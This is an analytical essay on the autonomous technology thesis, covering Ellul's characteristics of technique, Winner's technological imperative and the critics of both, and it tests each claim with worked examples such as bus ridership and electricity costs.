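# The autonomous technology thesis: Ellul, Mumford, Winner and the question of mechanism

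## What the autonomous technology thesis claims

The autonomous technology thesis is the claim that technology develops and spreads by its own logic, largely outside deliberate human direction. Its best-known twentieth-century versions come from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American critic Lewis Mumford and the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Philosophers, historians and sociologists have argued about it since, often without agreeing on what it means.

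The autonomous technology thesis contradicts the ordinary view of tools. In that view, a woman who wants a hole in a wall picks a drill, makes the hole and decides whether the drill did the job. She had her purpose before she chose the tool, and she remains the judge of both. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) identified three beliefs behind this view: that people know best what they have made, that they keep firm control over it, and that tools are neutral, so good or harm depends on how people use them.

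All three beliefs are reasonable about drills, but much less so about a power grid or a weapons programme. Hardly anyone who depends on an electricity network could explain how it works, and the engineers who run it each know only part of it. Control is also doubtful. Winner reported that every bureaucrat or expert he had met complained of having no real power. On neutrality, he asked who would call industrial technologies neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society.

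Winner used "autonomous technology" as a label for every view on which technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". In moral and political thought, autonomy means self-government. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives to itself, and heteronomous when its laws come from outside. In the case of technology, the outside law ought to be human will, so calling technology autonomous implies that people do not govern it as they should. Ellul accepted this implication and saw no room for human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy. Winner was more guarded. He granted that the idea is, at least on the surface, "patently bizarre", and he refused to give one verdict on it because he thought some versions much more substantial than others.

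### Three authors and their setting

Ellul (1912–1994) taught at the University of Bordeaux and published *La Technique* in 1954; the English translation, *The Technological Society*, appeared in 1964. His subject was technique, by which he meant all methods, mechanical or organisational, that people choose rationally for their efficiency. Mumford (1895–1990) wrote a long and fairly hopeful history of machines, *Technics and Civilization* (1934). His later history, *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), is much darker and describes the "megamachine", a large hierarchy with people as interchangeable parts. Winner (born 1944) studied political theory at Berkeley. In *Autonomous Technology* he tried to work out what was defensible in Ellul and added ideas of his own, such as reverse adaptation, the adjustment of human ends to the means available.

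The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, describes how technological determinism spread widely through the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War. Some scholars praised technology for modernising society, and others blamed it for a crisis of culture. The economist Clark Kerr, who was among those who praised it, wrote that arguing against industrialisation was now futile and that there was "no turning back". Kerr was also president of the University of California in December 1964, when the student activist Mario Savio told a crowd from the steps of Sproul Hall at Berkeley to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine. Winner dated his interest in the subject to that speech.

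He also noticed that scholars of modernisation described a process that was universal, irreversible and inevitable, which is most of what Ellul said about technique. Ellul and these scholars differed over whether to welcome it. Calling Ellul a pessimist therefore doesn't answer his argument, since the optimists had made much the same factual claim.

### What counts as technology

What the thesis claims depends heavily on how much the word "technology" covers. Winner traced the word's broadening through Webster's dictionary, which defined it in 1909 as the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts and in 1961 as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. To clarify the term, he divided technology into apparatus, technique and organisation. Apparatus means physical devices, such as tools, machines, weapons and gadgets. Technique, in his narrower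 use of the word, means skills, methods, procedures and routines. Organisation means social arrangements built for rational production, such as factories, bureaucracies, armies and research teams. He added "network" for systems that link people and apparatus over great distances. In an electricity supply, the turbines are apparatus, the control room's procedure for balancing load is technique, and the utility company is organisation. Ellul's *technique* includes all of these categories.

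Distinguishing apparatus from organisations answers one easy objection to the thesis. The political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would develop a volition of their own, and he was surely right about apparatus. But a utility company, with its staff, budgets and maintenance schedule, can hold to a course that no single employee would have picked. Once organisations count as technology, the technology that is supposed to be out of control includes people, so the thesis does not require machines to have a will.

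If every rationally run organisation is technology, then "people do not control technology" begins to mean "people do not control their institutions", which political thinkers knew long before anyone had a theory of technology. Ellul's definition is the most exposed to this objection because it covers rational methods "in every field of human activity". Winner defended it on the ground that English speakers now use "technology" just as broadly. Common usage does not answer the objection, because a defender of the thesis still has to say what the technical part of an institution contributes.

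### Autonomy and determinism

Technological determinism is the claim that technology is the main cause of social change, whereas the autonomy thesis is about what drives technology itself. Winner reduced strong determinism to two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Neither hypothesis is about where technology comes from, so both are compatible with people choosing it deliberately. For example, a planning ministry could choose its railways carefully, and the railways could then transform the country.

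Winner read Karl Marx as holding roughly this combination of views. Marx thought the "forces of production" (tools, machines, sources of energy and labour) had the leading role in shaping society, but he did not believe that technology evolves by itself. Not every invention transforms the society around it, either. The small steam engine that Hero of Alexandria built in antiquity remained a toy.

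In *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*, Hanks and Hanks (2015) separate the two claims in their account of Ellul. The first is that technology's own values come to guide technology. The second is that efficiency, the chief of those values, then comes to guide everything else. Other writers combine the claims. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval, defines determinism as the theory that technology follows its own logic of efficiency and acts on society from outside. When the claims are combined, evidence against one can be mistaken for evidence against both. If two cultures take up the same device in very different ways, that counts against the claim that technology acts on society from outside, but it leaves open the question of what produced the device.

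Even "determinism" covers several claims. The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted them into three readings in a chapter of *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. On the normative reading, people have adopted efficiency and productivity as their standards and stopped asking ethical or political questions about technology, so technical norms determine what happens. On the nomological reading (from the Greek for "law"), technology develops and shapes society in a law-like way, regardless of what people believe or want. On the unintended-consequences reading, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw and nobody can fully control.

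These claims are very different. A society could escape the normative kind of determinism by changing its mind, but the nomological kind rules that out. Unforeseen effects require no law of history, only limits to people's foresight.

Bimber argued that only the nomological reading deserves the name "technological determinism". According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the collection on the blog The Frailest Thing, he defined both words strictly and found that the other two readings failed the definitions. He then concluded from a study of Marx that a theory of history that met them would be implausible, and he wanted scholars to drop the term. The usual example of the nomological reading is Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), though it is less law-like than that label suggests. Heilbroner confined the problem to a period in which the forces of technical change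 have been unleashed but the agencies that might guide them are still rudimentary, so better agencies would presumably end it.

Bimber's argument is a good reason to be careful with the vocabulary, but it does not refute the autonomous technology thesis. A process can escape deliberate direction without obeying any law, and both of the readings he disqualified describe ways this might happen.

### Three strengths of the thesis

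The strong version of the thesis is that technology has its own laws. The American historian Henry Adams believed he had found one, a "law of acceleration". He roughly estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase, and he thought such a law would no more yield to human convenience than a law of mechanics would. Winner replied that Adams would have done better to look at America's growing population, new industrial cities and shrinking frontier. He made a related objection to writers who describe technology as evolving the way species do. In his view, they conclude that people play no part only because they started with categories that leave no room for deliberation and choice.

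The middle version of the thesis holds that people make choices when they design, buy, sell and regulate technologies, but that existing technical systems determine which options they have and which reasons seem good to them. Hanks and Hanks read Ellul this way. They point out that the personal computer industry did not have to grow up around San Jose. On their reading, this contingency is real but belongs to a larger tendency that no person or group directs.

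Ellul's own words support both readings. He wrote that technique has "its own special laws", which sounds like Adams. But he also asked his American readers to keep in mind that things would go as he described unless people pulled themselves together and asserted themselves, or some other decisive event intervened, and the laws of thermodynamics have no such exceptions. He accepted that barriers may stop any single technique, and claimed limitless progress only for the whole ensemble. The middle version is the more charitable reading of him, and critics who list examples of human choice most often miss it.

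In the weak version, people choose freely enough, but their choices add up to something nobody intended. Winner took his best case from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the reindeer-herding Skolt Lapps of northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region in the 1960s and used it for fishing trips. Herders saw that it would let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, and they bought their own. They then gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to their animals, and the reindeer went wild. The herds also became less fertile, possibly because the mechanised chase strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost cash to buy and run, so many families sold their stock and left herding altogether. A society with few differences of rank soon had clear winners and losers.

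Pelto did not think that technology alone explained the change, since differences between individual herders affected how each of them fared. The weak version can accommodate that. The main problem with it is that it may be true of everything people do. Winner quoted Solon of Athens as saying that nobody who begins an action can tell how it will end, and tax reforms and marriages can also have consequences nobody foresaw. Winner suggested that technology in modern societies is peculiar because people innovate in the expectation that a new device will do more than its makers planned. They count on unplanned benefits, but until recently they almost never took precautions against unplanned harms.

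### What an explanation has to contain

None of the three versions is worth much without a mechanism. A mechanism here is an account of who does what, why they do it, how their separate actions produce the claimed result, and what would stop the process.

The requirement to name the actors addresses an old objection. Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American military economy, disliked all talk of people as captives of their weapons because it distracts from the officials who make the decisions. People may be captives, he wrote, "but only of other men". An account that names the decision-makers and their reasons is consistent with his view, and it can still show that their decisions lead to an outcome none of them wanted.

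Authors most often leave out the stopping condition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this criticism of two recent accounts of gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over economy, culture and state step by step as AI replaces their participation. He observes that all the feedback loops in both accounts make matters worse and none would slow the process down. The same criticism applies to much of the older literature. Ellul did name a stopping condition, but "pull himself together" is too vague to act on.

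Winner observed that at a certain stage of technical development, the need to get about becomes a need for access to cars, airlines or something equivalent. That describes the result. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose that a bus line carries 500 passengers a day and the company needs 400 to pay for a bus every fifteen minutes. Then 150 passengers buy cars, because cars are quicker and keep off the rain. With 350 left, the company cuts the service to a bus every half hour to cover its costs. The longer wait persuades another 100 passengers to buy cars, though they might have been content with the original service.

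Other people respond to the same change. A supermarket moves to the edge of town, where land is cheap and customers can park. Builders put up houses far from the bus route because the buyers drive, and the council widens the road because most voters drive too. According to Hanks and Hanks, once homes stand far from shops, work and schools, some forms of transport become rational and others, such as subways, do not. A resident without a car then has trouble buying food. Nobody voted for that, so the weak version of the thesis holds. The middle version increasingly holds too, because the town's layout gives each newcomer a strong reason to drive. The strong version gets no support, since residents of Copenhagen and Houston have been able to buy the same cars for a century but depend on them to very different degrees.

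The council could have interrupted the process by paying for the fifteen-minute service through the lean years, or by allowing new houses only along the bus route. Expensive fuel would have slowed the switch to cars, and so would traffic jams, which make driving less attractive as more people drive. If a town kept its good bus service and compact streets but came to need cars anyway, this account would have missed a cause.

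## Ellul: how the most efficient method is chosen and multiplies

The managers in the bus example compared costs with fares before they cut their service. Such comparisons are central to Ellul's (1954) account in *The Technological Society*. He started from the technical operation, which is any action that follows a method to reach a particular end. Picking fruit is a technical operation if the picker climbs quickly and leaves the unripe fruit on the tree, and so is programming a computer. People have always done such things, so the technical operation cannot explain what is peculiar about modern societies.

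An operation becomes part of what Ellul called the "technical phenomenon" when people bring judgement and consciousness to it. Judgement means that someone compares the available methods and keeps the most efficient. Consciousness means that people see how much they gained by comparing, and try the same thing in fields they had left to habit or instinct. Ellul contrasts a swordsmith in Bechuanaland (now Botswana), who arrived at a good shape for a sword without calculation, with the French archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who later used modern knowledge of weapons to tabulate the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows. With a table like that, an official who had never made a sword could pick the best design and tell every smith to copy it.

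Comparing methods at first gives people more to choose from, because they start looking for new ones, but eventually leaves them with one. Since calculating efficiency takes training, the choice passes to specialists. Ellul found this search for the "one best means" in shaving, in the Normandy landings and in the cremation of thousands of deportees, and he wanted a definition of technique broad enough to cover them all. The economist Jean Fourastié had defined technical progress by the growth of output. Ellul objected that surgery, psychology and the hydrogen bomb were among the most developed techniques of the age but had little to do with output. He also thought that nobody could express most of the effects of technique in numbers, so a calculation of efficiency leaves out a great deal.

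Ellul argued that until the eighteenth century, techniques were limited enough that a person could use or reject them without losing much. Even Roman officials could do nothing about a man who was determined to evade military service. Technical change in those societies depended both on what worked and on what people decided. Ellul's characteristics of modern technique describe how it stopped depending on what people decided.

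### Automatism of choice

Automatism of choice is Ellul's claim that once people compare methods by efficiency alone, they have nothing left to choose. He thought a more efficient method beats a less efficient one just as four is greater than three, regardless of anyone's opinion. In his view, surgeons who find they can perform a formerly impossible operation do not choose to perform it. The person who appears to decide only records results, which a machine could also do.

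The comparison with numbers works only if there is a single number to compare. Suppose one operation saves 95 patients in 100 and keeps them in hospital for six weeks, while another saves 93 and sends them home after three days. Before arithmetic can settle which is more efficient, someone has to decide how much time in hospital two lives are worth, and the patient, the surgeon and the hospital's accountant may disagree. So automatism is doubtful unless everybody accepts one measure, in which case it is close to true by definition.

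Ellul noticed that firms sometimes abandon methods that looked efficient. Industrialists who had concentrated production in enormous plants, for example, were starting to disperse it again. He argued that they had analysed the results more thoroughly and found the big plants less efficient in some other respect. This argument is too easy, because it treats both building a plant and closing it as efficient choices. To test Ellul's claim that firms choose the most efficient method, an observer would have to know, before a firm decided, how it measured efficiency.

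Ellul had more trouble explaining why capitalists bought the patents on new machines and then left the machines unbuilt. He also reported that in 1933 buyers acquired the machinery of England's largest glass factory and destroyed it. He concluded that capitalism was obstructing automatism and that automatism would crush it. He was wrong, since capitalism outlasted the Soviet economy, which its admirers had praised for giving technical progress free play. The patent owners judged machines by profit, and the technically better machine was sometimes less profitable.

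A quarter of a century later he loosened the claim. In *The Technological System* (1980; French original 1977), Ellul accepted that engineers usually start with several possibilities and no obvious best choice. His example was the nuclear reactor. The Americans chose enriched uranium, while the French and British chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for bombs. After much testing and spending, he wrote, they all had to acknowledge that only enriched uranium was usable. People made decisions at every stage, but the trials eliminated those that went against technical criteria.

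Trial and error is a better mechanism than the instant calculation of 1954, because it specifies what people do: they try things, compare the results and drop the failures. Its outcome is also less definite. Canada has generated electricity commercially from natural uranium in heavy-water reactors since the early 1970s, so trial and error left at least two designs in use. Ellul was similarly overconfident when he declared that people never forgo a technical apparatus once they have it. Shortly afterwards he conceded that the United States had given up its supersonic airliner.

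Automatism also extends to activities that people had not previously organised by method. According to Ellul, Lenin turned politics into a technique that let even a mediocre politician keep to a coherent line and avoid catastrophe. Hitler's army used a superior military technique to hold out for three years against enemies with about five times its resources. An opponent without a comparable technique has to use far more resources or lose. In these cases, Ellul does explain why the efficient method wins. People who refuse it face rivals who have adopted it. This reason is quite different from the claim that four is greater than three.

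### Self-augmentation

If people always adopted the best available method and nobody invented new ones, change would soon stop. Ellul argued that it continues because techniques multiply, both by combining and by creating problems that call for more technique. He called this self-augmentation and used the term for several processes.

Ellul thought technique advances partly through small improvements made by a great many people. Mechanics altered the steam engine, teachers adjust their methods, and factory workers put ideas in the suggestion box. Eventually so many improvements accumulate that almost any trained person who works on the next problem will solve it. Ellul concluded that genius hardly matters any more. In 1977 he added that large firms are especially good at this work because they can pay for many failed experiments.

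People also carry techniques from one field to another. The internal combustion engine allowed engineers to build cars and submarines. Military planners devised operational research, a set of mathematical methods for making decisions, and civilians soon saw that they could use it for any decision. Finally, techniques have side effects. Kitchen units that ground up rubbish and washed it down the sink polluted the rivers, so engineers had to find ways to put oxygen back into the water. Ellul saw no end to such sequences.

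Ellul summed up self-augmentation in two laws. The first is that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible. The second is that it tends to follow a geometric progression, which multiplies by the same factor at every step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. His reason for the second law was that the more techniques there are, the more ways people can combine them.

Ellul was right about the combinations. A set of *n* techniques has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 techniques have 45 pairs and 100 have 4,950. But somebody has to test them. Suppose that 50 engineers can each test ten pairs a year and that one test in fifty produces a useful new technique. They will add ten techniques a year, even if they start with 1,000 techniques and have 499,500 pairs to choose from. This growth is arithmetic, contrary to Ellul's law.

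This model produces geometric growth only if the number of engineers also grows geometrically or each engineer becomes steadily more productive. Ellul reported that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, which could easily account for a doubling of inventions. If it does, the growth depends on the people who decide how many engineers to train and pay. By the figures Ellul gave in 1977, American spending on research and development rose from $300 million in 1946 to $25 billion in 1971. Better tools also make engineers more productive. Techniques contribute this part of the growth by themselves, but Ellul did not estimate its size.

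Ellul acknowledged exceptions to the law of irreversibility. Techniques disappear when a whole society collapses, and people may abandon a single technique that turns out to be harmful, though he insisted that they do so only by adopting another. Supersonic passenger flight is an awkward case for him. When the airlines retired Concorde in 2003, they had no aircraft as fast to replace it, so their passengers went back to crossing the Atlantic at 1960s speeds. A defender could answer that Concorde burned too much fuel and was therefore the less efficient aircraft. But then irreversibility means only that people do not go back to methods they consider worse, which is a much weaker claim than a law of history.

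### What simultaneous invention shows

The best evidence for self-augmentation is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Ellul pointed to nuclear fission, on which researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached nearly the same point by 1939. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both devised the calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both worked out a telephone.

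Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that the supply of clever people changes little from one generation to the next, so the timing of an invention must depend on the stock of existing knowledge and devices, which does change. By this reasoning, Europe would still have had calculus if Newton had died in infancy.

Robert Heilbroner used the same evidence in *Do Machines Make History?* to argue that inventions follow a fixed sequence, so societies could not have gone from the hand-mill to the hydroelectric plant without passing through the age of steam. He added that technology seldom leaps ahead of its time and that its next steps are often fairly predictable. His reason was that each step needs both knowledge and the ability to make things. James Watt, for example, understood his steam engine years before he could build a good one at full size, because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately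 enough until John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in the 1770s.

This evidence supports Ellul's point that individual inventors are usually replaceable, but it is weaker on his other points. A list of duplicated inventions leaves out those that only one person made and those that people could have made but never did. Inventors may also arrive at the same invention because they want the same thing. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, a problem that telegraph companies would have paid handsomely to solve. Existing knowledge made the telephone possible, and commercial demand helped lead both men to it at the same time.

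A fixed order also does not guarantee that every step will be taken. If B requires A, nobody gets B first, but they may stop at A. Ellul overstated the order in his own example when he wrote that nuclear research had to pass through the bomb before it could yield industrial power. His reason was that power stations present all the problems of a bomb and more. But physicists in Chicago had a working reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test. Canada, Japan and Sweden have since built nuclear power stations but no nuclear weapons. They benefited from other countries' military research, but building a power station does not require anyone to work out how to make a bomb explode.

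Simultaneous invention is very weak evidence that a technology will be adopted. Two inventors can file for patents on the same device in the same week, and nobody may ever buy it. Of the five countries that Ellul named, only the United States had an atomic bomb by 1945, after spending about two billion dollars on it. He attributed the difference to invasion, defeat and lack of means, and he admitted that governments would not have paid so much if they had not been aiming at war. These causes are political and economic, yet he endorsed the French politician Jacques Soustelle's 1960 remark about the bomb: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." The 1939 evidence supports only the claim that the bomb was possible.

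### One system, spreading everywhere

Ellul next argued that techniques form a single whole, which he called monism, so people cannot keep the good ones and discard the rest. His main example was the police, who adopt techniques for a good purpose. By 1951 the French police had fingerprint files, records of firearms and a punched-card index that let detectives search from any element of a crime. They also kept files on everyone they had ever suspected of anything, a group Ellul thought might include half of all adult men. He argued that to be certain of catching criminals, the police have to know what everybody is doing. This leads to general surveillance, which no tyrant has to plan and which most citizens welcome because they like order.

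An officer can use the same police index to find a burglar or a striking worker, so limits on its use have to come from elsewhere. Ellul went further, claiming that police techniques must end by turning the whole nation into a concentration camp. To support this claim, he needed to show that legislators and judges will always let the police have the files they want. His account of public opinion makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

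Ellul's stronger argument for monism was that nobody can separate a technique's side effects from its benefits. In Brazil, planters cleared forests to grow sugar cane, and the rivers became torrents, rain carried off the topsoil, and the land stopped producing food. Any agronomist of a century earlier would have called the clearing an advance. Ellul refused to blame greed or misuse, because the same act had produced both the crop and the erosion. His argument rests on how little people can foresee, so it does not require technology to have a will, or even government to be bad.

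Techniques also multiply because one creates the need for another, and this is the clearest mechanism Ellul gave. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers use up yarn faster than spinners could make it. James Hargreaves responded with the spinning jenny, which produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright then responded with a power loom. The motives are easy to infer. A shortage of yarn raises its price, so a spinner with a faster machine earns more, and a glut of cheap yarn rewards a weaver with a faster loom. The account even implies a stopping point, since the pressure disappears once spinning and weaving keep pace.

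In Ellul's account, the chain continued past the loom. Factory owners grouped their looms around a single engine, so they needed capital, customers and transport, and banks and railways grew to meet these needs. Workers crowded into cities, which needed planners, and the film industry made city life bearable. The state had to co-ordinate all this, and it turned to propaganda because people co-operate badly when they are merely forced to.

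He described every one of these links as necessary, but some were much stronger than others. The weavers needed yarn, and nothing else would do. Tired workers in an unpleasant city might have been satisfied with films, but also with football, allotments or a shorter working day. Further along the chain, the needs become vaguer and there are more ways to meet them.

Universalism is the spread of techniques across countries and into every part of life. Armies and merchants carry them abroad, and people who have lost a war to better weapons want those weapons. Ellul's most exact example was the oil port of Lavéra, near Marseille. Tankers of more than 30,000 tons could not use the older French ports, so crews unloaded them into small boats, at an extra cost of about three dollars a ton. French planners could avoid that cost only by building a port with the channel depth, docks and reservoirs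 that international shipping required. Any other country that wanted cheap oil had the same reason to build such a port.

Ellul was less careful on a larger scale. He claimed that technique had "already gained its victory over Buddhism", but Buddhism still has hundreds of millions of followers. People in two countries can use identical oil terminals and still disagree about rebirth. Ellul allowed that some local differences would persist but dismissed them as inessential, and it is hard to see what evidence could have persuaded him otherwise.

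### Autonomy from economics, politics and morality

The last characteristic of technique that Ellul lists is autonomy. In 1954 he wrote that economic and political developments no longer condition technical progress, and that technique is now the prime mover of everything else. Some readers took this to mean that nothing could affect technique at all. Ellul replied in 1977 that he had never meant anything so absolute. A sovereign state cannot do whatever it likes, but it is much more independent than a colony. Similarly, in his view, a shortage of capital or a stubborn government can delay technical progress but cannot set its direction.

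He thought that a mining project in Peru illustrated this well. In 1968 the Peruvian government asked the Soviet Union for help with the copper deposits at Cuajone. Soviet experts studied the site and advised the Peruvians to give the work to the Americans, who alone had the right technology. By early 1970 the government was in a quandary, because it had just expropriated a foreign oil company. The case shows that a shared hostility to Washington could not make up for missing equipment, though Ellul himself said that a country in this position could still choose to leave its copper in the ground.

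Ellul's general argument about politics is much harder to test. He wrote that a state that intervenes in technical matters for sentimental or theoretical reasons will achieve nothing or do harm. Otherwise it intervenes for reasons of political technique, and one technique is combining with another. Failed interventions therefore support his thesis, and so do successful ones, because they count as successes of technique. *Technology: Autonomous or Neutral*, an essay that criticises Ellul but also rejects the view that technology is value-neutral, objects more generally that his approach explains nothing because it seemingly explains so much. The objection is right about his argument on the state but too severe for his argument on the spinning jenny, where he could have turned out to be wrong.

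Ellul's case for autonomy from morality starts with specialists, who come to treat questions of good and evil as somebody else's business because their colleagues judge them by results. He supported this with a French government survey of March 1961, in which students at elite scientific schools almost unanimously denied that philosophy had any value. They found literature uninteresting but thought knowing French was useful for writing reports. Ellul argued that the demands of technical work eventually become an ethic of their own, which values precision, seriousness and hard work.

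The survey is fairly weak evidence for this, because a student who thinks philosophy lessons are a waste of time may still refuse to work on nerve gas. Ellul is more convincing when he describes a division of labour in which philosophers publish criticisms of technology for other philosophers, and engineers never read them.

### What Ellul said could prove him wrong

Ellul's January 1964 foreword for American readers is much more cautious than the book. The main text states laws, but in the foreword he suggested that if one may not speak of laws, one may at least speak of repetitions. He described his forecast as probable and said that events could prove it false. He gave three examples: a general war might destroy so much that no technological society remained; a growing number of people might recognise the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and resolve to upset the course of events;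 or God might intervene.

Ellul listed these possibilities and then set them aside. He compared himself to a doctor who predicts the course of a disease while knowing that the patient may be cured by a miracle or die unexpectedly of something else. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but it gives critics few ways to test his thesis. Only the second possibility is one that people could deliberately bring about and live to observe, and even that would be hard to recognise. If a city's voters forced the council to close the centre to cars, Ellul could call the result either a revolt against technique or an improved technique of traffic management.

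Ellul also answered the charge of fatalism. He argued that people were no freer in the past, when taboos and rites bound them as tightly as technique does now. He also denied that the outcome was fixed, since people could still assert themselves, and he called the book an appeal to the sleeper to awake. He thought people win freedom by overcoming necessity, starting by recognising it for what it is.

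As moral advice this is consistent, and it shows that readers who take him for a simple fatalist are wrong. It is harder to reconcile with his sociology. In the same foreword he maintained that an individual's acts and ideas currently have no influence on social, political or economic mechanisms. Yet the remedy he allowed for is that many individuals change their minds and act. He never explained how their acts would have influence together if each has none alone.

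### Who acts

In Ellul's account, specialists calculate, workers suggest improvements, port authorities dig channels and governments pay for laboratories. But he did not think that adding up their actions could explain technique as a whole. Matlack (2015) recounts a conference at which Ellul argued that technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could still govern individual technologies. Winner traced this way of thinking to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a society is a reality with its own characteristics, beyond those of its members. For that reason, Winner observed, pointing out that the United States has a science policy does not refute Ellul. Ellul could accept that officials choose which research to fund and still say that their choices make no difference to the whole.

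Winner thought Ellul plainly wrong to treat science and technique as identical. He also noticed that Ellul wrote as if technique had a soul, and concluded that this was more than a figure of speech. On his reading, Ellul believed that the ensemble of techniques develops a character, and possibly a spirit, or *Geist*, that none of its parts has. The belief was partly religious, since Ellul thought that people now worshipped Mammon in place of God. Winner proposed a more modest interpretation. People who doubt that souls exist sometimes treat the word "soul" as a stand-in for whatever they do not yet understand about human beings, and "autonomous technology" may similarly stand in for what they do not yet understand about the systems around them.

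Ellul's later book, published in French the same year as Winner's, reads almost like a reply. He now wrote that everything occurs "as if" the technological system grew by an internal force, and denied that he was imagining a deity with intentions. He compared the system to a market, which nobody sets out to create. It results when many people buy and sell, and it then follows laws that none of them chose.

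The comparison with a market is helpful, and it shows that Ellul lacked a comparable explanation for the system as a whole. Economists can explain how a market produces its results and what brings the process to rest. If there are too few apples, buyers bid up the price and growers plant more trees. Ellul could explain yarn and oil ports this well. For the whole system, he said that each decision-maker is already "technicized man", formed by his surroundings to want what the system needs. That may be true of many engineers, but it explains people's preferences by the process that those preferences were supposed to explain.

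In *The autonomy of technology*, a chapter of Paul Durbin's collection *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt (1987) argued that to speak of autonomy at all is "a fundamentally wrong way" to approach questions about technology. He did not reject everything in Ellul, and he found some promise in the idea that technology tends to bring about certain economic results. Pitt later defined technology as humanity at work, which helps explain his objection. If technology is something that people do, it cannot also escape their control. This definition keeps attention on the people who act, but it doesn't refute the weak version of the thesis, in which people's actions add up to something none of them intended, as when drivers create a traffic jam.

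David Roden, a British philosopher, tried to keep Ellul's process without the spirit. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he started from the fact that people can copy a technique from its original setting and use it in ways its inventors never considered. In closely connected societies, techniques spread quickly, combine with others and acquire further uses. Nobody can control such a network, because nobody can know how its parts will be used. Roden did not conclude that the network controls itself, since something can be outside human control without controlling anything, as the weather is. His version needs only copying, recombination and ignorance of the results, all of which are easy to observe. But he gives up Ellul's claim that the process has a definite direction, because techniques that can always acquire new uses need not develop in any particular direction.

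In 2023 the philosopher Adam Lovasz restated the thesis using the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann held that modern society consists of systems of communication, such as law, science and the economy, each of which deals with the world in its own terms. A court decides whether an act was legal, and moral outrage has no effect on the verdict until a lawyer turns it into a legal argument. If technique were such a system, the theory could easily explain how engineers might fail to respond to moral criticism, without supposing that some spirit controls them. But Luhmann did not count technology among these systems. Anyone who extends his theory to it has to show that there is a distinct kind of technical communication, separate from the payments of the economy and the findings of science.

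Neither Roden's account of copying nor Luhmann's account of systems gives an engineer a way to judge which of two methods is better. Ellul's standard was efficiency, and he explained convincingly what happens once people accept it. They adopt the same methods, combine them and repair the damage with further methods. He mostly assumed that people would accept this standard and agree on what to measure. When he tried to explain why, he usually appealed to a modern passion for technique, which itself needs explaining. His remarks about Lenin and the German army are more promising, because a general who knows that the enemy has a faster tank has a reason to want speed even if he has no passion for machines.

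## How a technology demands further technology and then resists change

Winner described a pressure that arises once people have decided to use a device: they have to supply whatever it needs to work. He called this the technological imperative: "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." The pressure doesn't depend on a passion for machines or on rivalry, such as a general wanting a faster tank because his enemy has one. The word "demand" is a figure of speech, since the only demands come from people who want the device to run.

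### The technological imperative

A person who chooses M as the means to X must also bring about the conditions M needs to work. Most of these involve further devices, skills or organisations, which have conditions of their own that must be met in turn. Kant called this kind of requirement a hypothetical imperative, because it binds only people who want the end. They can escape it by giving up X or finding another means. Winner admitted that the logic is not peculiar to technology. Having a child, for example, commits parents to years of further decisions. He thought that technologies differ only in having more requirements, and more routine ones.

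A town that chooses electric lamps for light after dark also needs a generator, wires and a voltage that suits both the generator and the lamps. Operators have to match the supply of current to demand from minute to minute. Winner called such requirements instrumental, and the lamps stay dark if the town neglects any of them. Other requirements are economic, meaning they concern the supply of resources such as energy, materials, labour and information. The power station needs coal, which someone has to mine and deliver, and electricians, whom nobody in the town had needed before. Winner's most striking example is the human heart, which became scarce only when surgeons learned to transplant it.

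Capital is a resource too, and the need to recover it can take a company well beyond its original purpose. Suppose the station can generate 1,000 kilowatts and costs $500 a day to own, whether or not it runs. If customers use its full output for lighting for five hours each evening, the company sells 5,000 kilowatt-hours and has to recover ten cents on each. If a tram line and a factory also draw a combined 600 kilowatts for ten daytime hours, sales rise to 11,000 kilowatt-hours and the cost to recover on each falls to about 4.5 cents. The manager therefore has good reason to seek out trams and factories, although the residents asked only for light. The essay *Momentum* gives a similar explanation for grids that cover whole continents, since power companies run most efficiently when they serve a wide area whose customers need electricity at different times.

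People have much more choice about economic requirements than about instrumental ones. Nobody can run a grid without balancing supply and demand, but engineers can use hydropower instead of coal, and a company can raise its prices instead of finding new customers.

New requirements can also appear in equipment that already works. Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, gave an example from shipping in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991). In the second half of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric lights and motors, and the iron and electric currents disturbed the magnetic compass. This was especially troublesome for navies, because their improved guns fired much further and a faulty reading made shots miss by more. Several inventors, including the American Elmer Sperry, responded with the gyrocompass,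 which depends on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields.

Hughes called a component that lags behind the rest of its system a "reverse salient", borrowing a military term for an irregularity in a battle line. He also explained that the process stops once the components work together again, because inventors then have nothing left to correct. It continues only while somebody keeps improving some part of the system. In Sperry's case, governments kept it going by paying for research during an arms race.

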